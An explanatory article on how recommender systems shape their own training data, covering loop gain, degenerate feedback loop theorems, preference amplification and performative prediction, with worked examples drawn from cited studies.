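# Measuring how strongly recommender systems shape their own training data

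## How does a recommender come to train on its own effects?

A recommender system is software that chooses or orders items (videos, posts, songs, products) for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond to each item. YouTube's home page runs on one, and so do most social media feeds and the rows of suggested products in online shops. The predictions are based on records of what people clicked, how long they watched and what they skipped. But people can only click on what they see, and the recommender chose much of what they saw. Its output therefore helps produce the data that engineers use to train its next version.

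In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) define this feedback loop as a cycle in which people's choices determine the training data and the system's outputs influence the choices that come next. Engineers at several large platforms have described the loop in their own systems, so its existence is hardly in dispute. Its strength in any particular system is much harder to establish because outsiders rarely get the proprietary data, observation periods are short, and, as Barlacchi and colleagues also point out, other researchers struggle to reproduce the results.

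### One video, once round the loop

When a viewer finishes a cooking video on YouTube, the recommender has billions of videos to choose from, so it works in stages. The first stage narrows them to a list of candidates. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that YouTube uses for this stage, adapted from one of Google's Gemini language models. In the paper's experiments, the model took in roughly the last hundred videos the viewer had watched, plus some facts about the viewer and the current video, and generated identifiers for videos the viewer might watch next. Later stages score the candidates and put them in order.

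The score usually combines several predictions. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ranking model for YouTube Music's home page predicts the chance of a click, the watch time and several other kinds of engagement. Another layer of software merges these predictions into a single order and applies its own rules, for instance to spread the list across different artists.

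Suppose the recommender ranks a video about sharpening knives second, and the viewer sees it near the top of the screen. The viewer can watch it, ignore it or click "not interested", and the service logs the response. YouTube tells creators on a help page that its systems use this choice, then how much of the video people watch, and then likes and survey answers. It says it gets over 80 billion such signals a day. The viewer might also ignore the list and search for something else. Barlacchi and colleagues include this in their simulations through an adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently, and there would be no feedback loop if that rate were zero.

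Retraining completes the feedback loop. In each of the candidate model's training examples, the correct answer is a video that somebody clicked, and the engineers favour clicks that score well on a reward formula they wrote by hand. The model trains on roughly 250 million examples a day, and the click on the knife video can now become one of them. A cookery video that ranked four-hundredth and was never shown leaves no response in the log. The new model then scores both videos again, which completes one cycle, from one set of recommendations to the next set that reflects the resulting data.

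### The data route and the user route

Even a viewer whose tastes never changed would generate a log full of knife videos, with none of the cookery videos that the system never showed. This part of the loop is the data route, and it works because users can respond only to what the system shows them.

Engineers at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, trained their first ranking model on logs from before any ranking model existed (*Related Pins at Pinterest*, 2017). Months later they trained a model with the same features on fresh data and could not beat the old one. Their hypothesis was that the newer logs covered only the pins that the old model had ranked highly, while a new model had to score all the candidates. They did not isolate this cause experimentally, but they acted on it by setting aside a small share of traffic and showing those users a random sample of candidates in random order.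 Deliberately showing items that the model does not rank highest is called exploration. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues at Google, likewise lists selection biases in user feedback among the problems that their video ranker had to overcome.

Position on the screen affects the training data in the same way, since people click the top item partly because it is at the top. Ranganathan and colleagues tested a common correction on YouTube Music. During training, a small side-network accounts for the effects of position and of the type of device or app, and engineers remove it before the model goes live. Over two weeks, impressions of the least-shown fifth of items rose by 9.2% relative to the control group, and engagement with music new to the listener rose by 4.7%. The old placements had therefore probably been influencing the new scores. The figures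 don't measure that influence cleanly, because an earlier model chose those positions partly for good reasons, so correcting for position can also remove real information about what people like.

The user route is the part of the loop in which exposure changes people's tastes, habits or beliefs. After a month of knife videos, the viewer may have bought a whetstone and started looking for more. This route is hard to measure because the log looks much the same whether or not the viewer has changed. A rising count of knife videos watched could come from a viewer with a new hobby or from one with an old, mild interest and few alternatives on the screen.

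Two popular terms divide along this line. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what the system shows a user, whether or not the user changes, and the data route can produce one unaided. An echo chamber is the reinforcement of a user's existing interest or opinion through repeated exposure, which needs the user route. (The theory of runaway loops has a stricter term, degeneracy, for an interest that moves without limit away from where it began.)

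The third route is through the people who make the videos. YouTube tells channel owners that recommendations depend partly on whether viewers click, watch and engage when the system offers them a video. A creator who acts on this will make different videos, or at least write different titles, and the next cycle will then draw on different material. The guidance gives creators a motive to adapt, but neither the Pinterest episode nor the YouTube Music test provides evidence of how much they do.

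### Where a decision re-enters the system

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) offers a finer division. It treats any machine-learning system that makes decisions about people as a pipeline. A person comes from some population, with real characteristics that the system cannot see directly. The system observes some of the person's features, predicts an outcome and makes a decision, and the real outcome may later be added to the training data. The paper sorts feedback loops into five types by which point in this pipeline the decision alters. Pagan and colleagues checked these types against 24 papers on feedback and fairness and found that they covered every example.

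To illustrate, they simulated a recommender with one video and 1,000 users in two groups. The system shows the video to users whose predicted interest exceeds 0.5, and retrains after each round. The first group starts out more interested in the video than the second in all but the feature example.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Result in the simulated recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Users who get no recommendation leave; the less keen group shrinks from 504 users to 89 |
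| Individual | The person's real interest | High interest rises further and low interest falls further |
| Feature | The recorded traits that the model takes as input | The record at first understates one group's interest, and the loop removes the error |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | Predictions soon become accurate for the keener group, and much later for the other |
| Outcome | The response, before the system records it | Predictions settle about 0.2 away from real interest, too high for one group and too low for the other |

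The individual loop is the user route. The ML model loop is the simplest form of the data route. The feature and outcome loops are closer to the data route than to the user route, because the person's interest doesn't change in either of them. The sampling loop doesn't fit either route well, because the audience changes even though nobody's taste does.

These results illustrate the types but are not evidence about real platforms. For example, the polarisation in the second row follows almost directly from a rule the authors wrote in, that each recommendation raises a user's interest and each omission lowers it. The feature row is usefully surprising because the loop makes the system more accurate.

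Pagan and colleagues also describe adversarial versions of the individual and feature loops, in which people respond strategically to the decision rule. A student may study harder to meet a college's published admission criteria, or only drill for the test. Video creators seem to face the same choice, since they can improve the video or only its thumbnail.

### A loop with one variable

A very small model is enough to give "strength" a meaning. Let the score be the system's prediction for one kind of video and one user, and suppose that each cycle turns it into the next score by a fixed rule:

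next score = a + g × current score

Here a is the influence from outside the loop, such as the user's own searches or links from friends. The loop gain, g, is how much a one-unit change in this cycle's prediction changes the next cycle's prediction.

If the score starts at zero, it is a after one cycle, a + ga after two, and a + ga + g²a after three. When g is between 0 and 1, each addition is smaller than the last, and the sum approaches a/(1−g), the score that satisfies s = a + gs. The loop therefore multiplies the outside push, a, by 1/(1−g). A gain of 0.3 multiplies it by about 1.4, a gain of 0.5 by 2, and a gain of 0.9 by 10. At a gain of 1, the score rises by a every cycle and never settles, and above 1 it grows faster each cycle. Real scores can't grow forever (a click probability can't exceed 1), so in practice a score with a gain above 1 grows until it reaches a limit.

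The rule above is linear and its feedback is positive, but it settles for every g below 1. Pagan and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems.

The multiplier also rises more steeply as the loop gets stronger. An error of 0.05 hardly matters at the low end, where moving from 0.30 to 0.35 raises the multiplier from 1.43 to 1.54, but the same error between 0.90 and 0.95 doubles it from 10 to 20. Judging whether a strong loop is dangerous therefore requires a far more precise estimate than confirming that a weak loop is weak.

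Gains can also be negative, in which case retraining counteracts part of a push. At g = −0.5, a push of 1 settles at about 0.67. Ranganathan and colleagues multiplied the scores of new releases on YouTube Music by a bonus factor. Impressions of new releases jumped in the first days and fell back to normal within a few more. According to them, the extra impressions attracted few clicks, and the model scored new releases lower after it was next trained on that data. The experiment can't be used to estimate g, because the home page also has separate rules that demote overexposed items, and those rules act faster than retraining. The measured exposure of new releases reflects the combined effect of retraining and these rules.

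Most studies measure only one link in the loop. Along any one route, the gain g is how much the score changes exposure, times how much exposure changes the recorded response, times how much that response changes the next score. With made-up values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the gain is 0.2. A loop can therefore be weak even when one link has a large effect, and if any link has zero effect, that route contributes nothing. When several routes operate at once, their contributions add.

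### How long is a cycle?

The gain g determines how many cycles a loop needs to approach its resting value. A loop with g = 0.3 covers nine-tenths of the distance in 2 cycles, while a loop with g = 0.9 needs 22. Depending on how the system is engineered, those 22 cycles could take an afternoon or two years.

At the fast end, *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, though the product it names is BytePlus Recommend. The system pairs each user action with the information used to make the recommendation, trains on the pair as it arrives, and copies the updated parameters for individual users and items to the live model every minute or so. The rest of the network updates daily, so twenty-two cycles could mean 22 minutes for one part of the model and three weeks for another. In a replay of a public advertising dataset, shortening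 the update interval from five hours to thirty minutes raised average AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates clicks from non-clicks, from 79.66 to 79.80. Even small gains like this give firms a commercial reason to shorten the cycle.

YouTube Music's ranker trains continuously on the past four weeks of logs. One day's behaviour makes up about a twenty-eighth of that window, so a change enters the training data gradually over weeks, with no clear boundary between one cycle and the next. The user route may operate on a different timescale, since people's preferences need not change at the rate the model updates.

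Comparing systems therefore requires both the gain and the cycle length. A loop with a gain of 0.5 and an hourly cycle nearly doubles a push by the evening and then stops amplifying it. A loop with a gain of 0.9 and a monthly cycle has amplified the push less after a month, but after a couple of years its effect is five times as large as the first loop's.

A comparison would be useful because the more obvious measures understate these systems' influence. A recommender takes no actions in the world, such as sending emails or spending money on someone's behalf, so a scheme that rated software by its permissions would rank it near the bottom. Yet YouTube's recommender selects much of what billions of people see, so its influence would need a different measure.

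## When does a feedback loop run away?

A score in the one-variable loop runs away when the gain g is above 1. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) ask a similar question about users, namely when repeatedly showing someone the same kind of thing makes their interest in it grow without limit. Several later papers extend their model or dispute it.

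The model gives a user an interest μ(a) in each item a, which can be a single video or a whole category. A large positive μ means the user is keen, and a negative one means dislike. At each step the system shows some items, the user clicks or doesn't, and the interests change. Jiang and colleagues measure how far the whole set of interests has moved from where it began:

‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = √( sum over items of (μₜ(a) − μ₀(a))² )

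Interest is weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, this distance eventually exceeds any bound, even if it later shrinks (lim sup = ∞). It is strongly degenerate if, with probability 1, the distance eventually stays above any bound (lim = ∞).

In the paper's simulations, a user with interest μ clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which stays between 0 and 1 even if the interest grows without limit. An interest of 3 already means a 95% chance of a click. A user whose interest has run away therefore clicks almost always or almost never.

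### What the two theorems assume

Both theorems concern a single item that the system shows at every step, for ever. Interest then follows

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + f(μₜ, ξₜ)

where ξ is random noise. Write F(μ, x) for the probability that the next change is x or less when interest stands at μ.

The first theorem shows that interest is weakly degenerate if F is continuous at x = 0 and there is a threshold μ° with F(μ, 0) < 1 everywhere at or above it and F(μ, 0) > 0 everywhere at or below it. These inequalities mean that interest always has some chance of rising when it is at or above the threshold, and some chance of falling when it is at or below it. The result holds because, within any range from −B to B, the chance of an outward step of some minimum size never drops below a fixed positive number. A long enough streak of outward steps will therefore eventually occur and move the user's interest out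 of the range.

These conditions are so easy to meet that the conclusion means little. Suppose a user's interest falls halfway back to zero at every exposure, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 added each time. Over a million exposures, the furthest it would get from zero is about 6. This loop is weakly degenerate because a rare run of noise will eventually push interest past any bound, but it is not a runaway loop in the ordinary sense.

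The second theorem adds two conditions. No single step may exceed a fixed size c, and the average change must be greater than some ε > 0 at all sufficiently high levels of interest and less than −ε at all sufficiently low ones. Interest then goes to +∞ or −∞ with probability 1, because the noise averages out while the drift keeps adding up. Jiang and colleagues call their conditions very mild. That is fair for the first theorem, but the second assumes that people who are already extremely interested become more so by at least a fixed amount per exposure on average, indefinitely, and that assumption is what is in dispute.

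Both theorems also leave out the recommender, because with one item there is nothing to choose. Interest runs away because clicking raises interest, which leads to more clicking. A television channel that repeated one programme all day could have the same effect on its viewers. Jiang and colleagues accept this and conclude that the recommender can only speed the process up or slow it down. The theorems therefore cover only the link from exposure to the user's response, and they don't determine g, which also depends on ranking and retraining.

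### Two users who look alike at first

The paper's simplest case has no noise:

μ(t+1) = (1 + k) μ(t) + b

Suppose each exposure changes a user's interest by k times its current level, plus a constant b. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. If k is above 0, interest grows exponentially, or falls exponentially if it starts below −b/k. If k is below −2, interest swings back and forth more and more widely.

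With k = 0.02 and b = 0, interest doubles about every 35 exposures. Compare that user with a second one, for whom k = −0.02 and b = 0.02, when both start at 0.5:

| Exposures | k = 0.02, b = 0 | k = −0.02, b = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 35 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.93 |
| 350 | 512 | 1.00 |

The first user's interest runs away and the second's levels off at 1, but after ten exposures their interest is nearly the same. A short experiment that finds rising interest therefore can't distinguish the two cases. Measuring interest would be hard even over a long period because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, nobody observes it directly, and a platform would need a proxy.

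### The recommender sets the speed

Jiang and colleagues then simulated recommenders that do choose. Each had 100 items and showed five per step for 5,000 steps, and the results are averages over 30 runs. Every item had its own step size, δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. A click changed the user's interest in the item by δ, and a showing without a click changed it by −δ. The authors define degeneracy speed as the distance interest has moved divided by the number of steps. From fastest to slowest, the five recommenders were:

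| Recommender | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Knows every item's δ and shows the largest |
| Oracle | Knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the highest |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item from its record and shows the highest draws |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Adds a bonus for items it has rarely shown, and tries every new item first |
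| Random | Shows items at random |

All the recommenders except Random quickly narrowed their recommendations to five items. Random also changed users' interests, but slowly, because it spread five slots across 100 items, so each item was shown on average only a twentieth of the time.

Exploration usually slows degeneracy, but Jiang and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the Oracle's rankings sped it up. Without noise, the Oracle keeps showing the items the user liked best at the start, which may not be the ones that reinforce interest fastest. With a little noise, it can find more reinforcing items, which it then keeps showing. Degeneracy slowed only when they added more noise. Engineers at Pinterest showed random pins to repair their training data, which makes sense if tastes are fixed. If tastes respond to exposure, the same data can also be used to find which items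 change the user most.

The paper's other remedy is a supply of new items. A system that fills five slots per step and never shows anyone the same item more than 100 times needs one new item every 20 steps, so the pool of candidates must grow at least linearly with time. But over 10,000 steps, both Oracles still ran away at every growth rate tested because they kept choosing the same top-ranked items. Thompson sampling stopped degenerating only when the pool grew linearly, by five items a step.

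Under Random and UCB, interest appeared to stop drifting even when the pool grew with the square root of time, but at least for Random, this may be only because the simulation was too short. At that growth rate, Random shows an original item about 130 times in 10,000 steps and about 1,800 times in a million, so interest would keep drifting.

These remedies also have a downside for users. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that each person has a limit beyond which additional unfamiliar content brings no benefit, and that a platform's overall metrics can look stable even after some users have passed it.

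### When similar items move together

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) criticizes the DeepMind model on two grounds. The model has no systematic method for choosing recommendations, and it treats items as independent, so a user's liking for one knife video has no bearing on their liking for another. The first criticism applies more to the theorems than to the simulations, which do include working recommenders. The second is more serious, and it also weakens the growing-pool remedy, because if new knife videos all feed the same interest, each one acts as a repeat exposure.

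Kalimeris, then at Harvard, and his three co-authors at Facebook instead studied matrix factorisation, a standard technique that describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers. One number might reflect comedy versus drama. The system multiplies the user's list, u, by the item's list, x, entry by entry and adds the products to get a score, s. It predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It shows high-scoring items more often, and after each response it adjusts u to reduce its prediction error.

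The user's real probability of liking the item differs from the prediction by a drift:

real probability = σ(s) + γ × α × r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

The sensitivity γ, between 0 and 1, is how easily the user is swayed, and α is the room left before the probability reaches 0 or 1. The drift function r is positive for positive scores and negative for negative ones. It peaks at a score of about 0.7 and then declines, because people with firm opinions are assumed to move less. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.7, the system predicts a 67% chance of a like, but the real chance is 83%. The system raises the score to match, but the real probability then rises again.

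Their central proof shows that the length (norm) of the user vector u grows at every update. On average, each update multiplies u by the matrix I + Σ cₓxxᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, x is an item's feature vector, and every cₓ is positive. If the items' features cover every direction, this matrix lengthens any nonzero u. The vector therefore stays fixed only at u = 0, which represents a user with no preferences, and moves away from 0 from any other starting point.

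A vector can keep growing and still stay below a limit, though. The sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on never passes 2, for example. At a score of 3, the drift function has fallen below 0.001, so growth nearly stops. The proof also holds for any schedule of learning rates (the size of each update), including those that shrink fast enough for the vector to level off. It therefore doesn't establish degeneracy in Jiang's sense, and Kalimeris and colleagues leave the rate of growth as an open question.

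A more basic problem is that the user in this model has no taste independent of the system's score. If the system wrongly gave opera a score of 0.7, the user would like opera 83% of the time. The gap between prediction and reality can never close because the model defines the user as always staying ahead of the prediction.

### The live test at Facebook

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They looked for users for whom borderline nudity that broke no rules made up more than 25% of the videos they saw, averaged over a week. For the treatment group, they multiplied these videos' scores by 0.1. The experiment lasted three weeks, with 37,000 users in each group. The treated users saw progressively less of this material than the control group, and their overall interaction with content, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%.

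In the experiment, cutting the score of one kind of video reduced heavily exposed users' exposure to it without reducing their engagement. The experiment didn't test whether the feedback loop had caused the heavy exposure, or whether anyone's taste had drifted. To test that, the researchers could have restored the original scores after three weeks, shown both groups the same random sample of videos, and compared their responses.

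The engagement result fits poorly with the theory. If repeated exposure had made these users increasingly keen on borderline videos, removing the videos should have reduced engagement. A simpler explanation is that the ranker overestimated how much these users wanted the videos, or that the users had tired of them.

### How often people follow the prediction

*Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) describes the conditions for a loop in terms of two parameters. Usage, p, is the probability that a person relies on the system's prediction. Adherence, s, is how widely their decisions scatter around the prediction, so a low s means they follow it closely. The paper's example is a house-price estimator, simulated on data from Boston. Buyers and sellers see the estimate, and a share p of them set a price near it. Those prices enter the training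 data, and the model retrains on the most recent sales.

The model's measured accuracy climbed towards perfect because it was increasingly tested on data that its own predictions had shaped. Khritankov's rule of thumb is that a loop becomes possible when p exceeds 0.5 and s is below 1, but the exact thresholds depended on the model. At p = 0.75, a loop required s below about 1.25 with a linear model and below 0.5 with a more flexible one.

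This isn't a runaway loop in Jiang's sense. Suppose the estimates are 10% too high. At p = 0.75, three-quarters of new sales carry the same error, so once new sales have replaced the old data, the retrained model is about 7.5% too high. The gain g is therefore roughly p, and the error fades unless everybody follows the estimate. Adherence changes the scatter but does not change g. A loop can make a model look almost perfectly accurate even when g is well below 1.

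*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) extends the analysis to people who follow predictions less closely. In its simulations on synthetic data, prediction errors shrank towards zero when everyone copied the prediction exactly (p = 1, s = 0), stayed about the same when few people used it (p = 0.1, s = 0.9), and grew when everyone used it but scattered widely around it (p = 1, s = 3). For a recommender, the nearest equivalent of p, the share of people using the prediction, is the adoption rate in the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues.

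### Boredom, forgetting and other brakes

Interest runs away in these models because nothing pulls it back. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems*, added two kinds of disturbance to Jiang's model. Random noise in the user's interests slowed the loop but didn't stop it. "Interest restarts" did limit it. In a restart, the user partly or wholly loses an interest, perhaps because they have satisfied it or something outside the system has replaced it.

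Very rare restarts are enough to keep expected interest bounded. Take an item that the system always shows and the user always clicks, with an average gain of 0.005 per click. After 5,000 steps without restarts, interest has risen by 25. If each step carries a 1% chance of a complete restart, Khritankov and Pilkevich's formula caps expected interest at about 0.005 × (1/0.01 − 1), or 0.5, which corresponds to a click probability of 62%. The system would still count as weakly degenerate, since a very long run without a restart will eventually happen. Khritankov and Pilkevich leave estimating restart rates from real behaviour to future work.

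Exposure can increase liking without causing a runaway. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) models the mere-exposure effect, in which people tend to like things more as they become familiar. In the model, each exposure moves the user's preference a fixed fraction of the way towards the item shown. This is Jiang's linear case with a negative k, so repeated exposure brings the preference to the item and no further. Curmei and colleagues criticise earlier models because they all predict extreme preferences, but don't claim that their own model would fit data from a real platform.

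Experiments suggest that exposure can greatly raise or lower how much people like something, even over short periods. In one, each additional showing of a product image raised its rated attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute in. Neither experiment involved a recommender, but they suggest that k changes with the amount of exposure. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) describes the pattern for repeated consumption as an inverted U, in which interest rises with familiarity and then falls with satiation. If this pattern holds at high exposure, the second theorem's main condition fails.

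Satiation also changes what a good recommender should do. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) shows that when items are equally appealing and people tire of them in the same predictable way, the best policy is to rotate them. Rotation is best only if the designers optimise for more than the next click. It also matters whether people tire of an item or of the whole category. The simulator in *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) includes both, and simulated users get bored with a category once it accounts for five of their last ten clicks.

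Recent theory adds outside influences to the feedback loop. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) draws on the Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion, in which people influence one another but stay attached to their initial views, and that attachment restrains the feedback. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) adds users' social networks, though friends can reinforce an interest as easily as moderate it. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, treat users, the recommender and creators as three systems that respond to one another. They warn that a one-off correction may not last, because the loops that produced the problem are still running.

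But limits on some interests may not protect the user. In Jiang's simulation, about half the items had a negative δ, meaning that clicking on an item lowered interest in it and seeing it without clicking raised interest. Interest in those items tends to return to zero, much as it would with satiation, so the paper is wrong to say that interest in every item runs to infinity. The recommenders still narrowed to the five most reinforcing items. Someone who tires of nearly everything could still have one interest that grows with each click, and a system that ranks by predicted clicks would probably find it.

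## What does the theory of performative prediction measure?

The theory of performative prediction describes what happens when engineers keep retraining a model on data that the model has influenced. It treats users as a black box that produces data, whereas the theorems of Jiang and colleagues describe how one user's interest changes and leave out the recommender.

A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be quiet and sends everyone down it, the road becomes busy. If a recommender predicts that a user will click on a video and puts it at the top of the screen, the click becomes more likely. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would always make it wrong. In 1954,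 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that this need not happen. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, then at least one forecast will come true after publication. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to machine learning, where the forecast is a whole model that engineers retrain.

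### The distribution map

Let θ be the list of numbers (parameters) that defines a model. The distribution map, D, maps each θ to the distribution of data that arises once that model is live. For a video recommender, D(θ) describes the log of which viewers saw which videos and how they responded. The map therefore covers two links of the feedback loop, from score to exposure and from exposure to response. It includes both the data route and the user route but doesn't separate them.

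The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes:

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − φ‖, for every pair of models θ and φ

Here ‖θ − φ‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers, and W is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, W is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times the distance it travels. If a new model made every viewer watch two minutes more, W would be 2. If it made only a tenth of viewers watch more, by 20 minutes each, W would also be 2. A small effect on everyone can therefore give the same W as a large effect on a few.

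### Stable models and optimal models

A model's risk is its average loss, or prediction error, on some set of data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it has the lowest risk on the data that it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. They call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest risk when each model is judged on its own data.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for a knife video shown to two equal groups of viewers. Let X be +1 for keen viewers and −1 for the others. The model predicts a click with probability ½ + θX, and the real probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The term μ is the difference between the groups before any prediction, and εθ is the difference that the prediction adds. With squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1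 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2:

| Model | θ | Predicted clicks, keen viewers | Actual clicks, keen viewers | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions come true, but the optimal model has lower error. The optimal model's predictions are wrong because it exaggerates how much the groups differ, and this exaggeration pushes both groups towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

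### When does retraining settle?

Repeated retraining means finding the best model for the current data, deploying it, collecting the resulting data, and starting again. G(θ) denotes the model that retraining produces after θ has been deployed.

The main theorem needs two properties of the loss. It must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere, as a function of the parameters, with curvature at least m. (The original papers write this as γ.) It must also be smooth, so that moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β. Then

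‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/m) × ‖θ − φ‖

If εβ/m is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After k rounds, the distance to that model is at most (εβ/m)ᵏ times the original distance.

The proof compares what happens after deploying two different models, θ and φ. The data they produce differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so the slopes of the average loss differ by at most β times that. At G(φ), the best model for φ's data, the slope is zero on φ's data, so it is at most εβ‖θ − φ‖ on θ's data. Strong convexity makes the slope on θ's data at least m times the distance from G(φ) to G(θ), the best model for θ's data. That distance is therefore at most (εβ/m)‖θ − φ‖. Each retraining multiplies the gap between any two models by at most εβ/m, so if εβ/m is below 1, repeated retraining brings them all towards one point.

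Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the assumptions is missing. In one example, the outcome drops from 1 to 0 once the prediction reaches ½, so the retrained model's predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that retraining will fail, though. The same paper simulates loan applicants who adjust three of their ten recorded features to improve their scores from a credit-scoring model. It also tests a form of retraining that takes only one small step per round. This form converged for low values of ε, even though every value tested was too high for the theorem to guarantee convergence.

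### The ratio and the loop gain

In the simplest case, the ratio is the loop gain. Suppose the model is a single number θ, such as a predicted watch time, and the data have mean a + εθ and a fixed spread when θ is live. The best prediction under squared error is the mean, so

next θ = a + ε × current θ

This is the one-variable loop, with g = ε. Both β and m equal 2, so εβ/m is also ε, and the stable point is a/(1 − ε). *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) simulates a version with several dimensions, where the condition for convergence is also ε < 1.

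Convergence therefore guarantees little, since even the loop with a gain of 0.9, which multiplies an outside push by 10, converges.

### Could ε rank recommenders by strength?

Outside this simple case, ε is a poor measure of how strongly a recommender shapes its training data, because it is an upper bound over all pairs of models, including pairs that nobody would deploy. A recommender whose loop has a gain of 0.9 for knife videos and zero for every other topic can have the same ε as one with a gain of 0.9 for every topic.

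It also counts changes in the data that have no effect on the next model. Suppose that deploying θ leaves the average watch time at a but splits viewers into two halves, one watching 5θ minutes more than a and the other 5θ minutes less. The data move a long way, so ε is 5 and the theorem guarantees nothing. But retraining under squared error returns a every time, so g is zero. (The split could still matter a great deal to the viewers.)

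ε measures distance, so it has no sign. In the one-variable case, gains of 0.9 and −0.9 both give an ε of 0.9, although the first loop amplifies an outside push and the second dampens it.

ε also depends on the units in which the model's parameters are stored. If engineers stored the predicted watch time in tenths of a minute, the predictions and the viewers would be the same, but ε would fall tenfold. The ratio εβ/m would stay the same under this change because β and m would change too. Neural networks have no such simple conversion, since very different weights can produce identical predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore makes the distribution map depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This approach is closer to g, which compares one prediction with the next.

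Recommender users see a ranking, not the predictions behind it, and a ranking can change suddenly. If two videos are nearly tied for first place for one user, a tiny change in a score swaps them, and that user's data change abruptly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such abrupt changes are common wherever a decision depends on whether a prediction passes a threshold, and that they can quickly destabilise retraining. Averaging over millions of users whose near-ties fall in different places probably smooths out much of this, but then ε describes the whole population and may not describe any one person well.

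The ratio also depends on choices unrelated to users. In the one-variable case, adding a penalty of rθ² to the squared error reduces the gain from ε to ε/(1 + r). If ε is 0.9 and r is 0.5, the gain falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the resting point falls from 10a to about 1.7a. Engineers can therefore weaken a loop without changing how users respond to predictions, so an auditor would need to know the training objective as well as the users' response.

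Many working recommenders don't meet the theorem's conditions, because neural networks and matrix factorisation generally have non-convex losses. Some newer work drops the condition on ε. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves a result for convex losses under any distribution map, including discontinuous ones.

### Populations that remember

In the basic map, deploying a given model must produce the same data whether it is the first model users have met or the fiftieth. This assumption is reasonable for a pure data route, where tastes stay fixed, but bad for the user route, because someone who has watched knife videos for a year may not respond to the next one as a newcomer would.

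*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the response depend on both the model and the population's current state. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a simple example in which a share λ of the population stays as it was in each round and the rest responds to the current model.

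Even this much memory makes short experiments misleading. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the full response, once everyone has adjusted, is ε = 0.8. If engineers change the model by one unit and hold it there, the data move by 0.08 after one cycle, a tenth of the eventual response, and by about 0.52 after ten. If they instead retrain every cycle, the loop still settles at five times the outside push, as it would without memory, but it takes 114 cycles rather than 11 to get nine-tenths of the way there.

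Other papers model different kinds of memory. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) gives the example of a loan applicant who needs months to build a credit history. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), the model's accuracy for each group determines how the mix of groups changes, which resembles the sampling loop described by Pagan and colleagues. If where users end up depends on where they started, there may be no single long-run response to measure. Brown and colleagues' conditions for convergence rule this out, but somebody would have to check that they hold for a real audience.

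### Estimating the response from data

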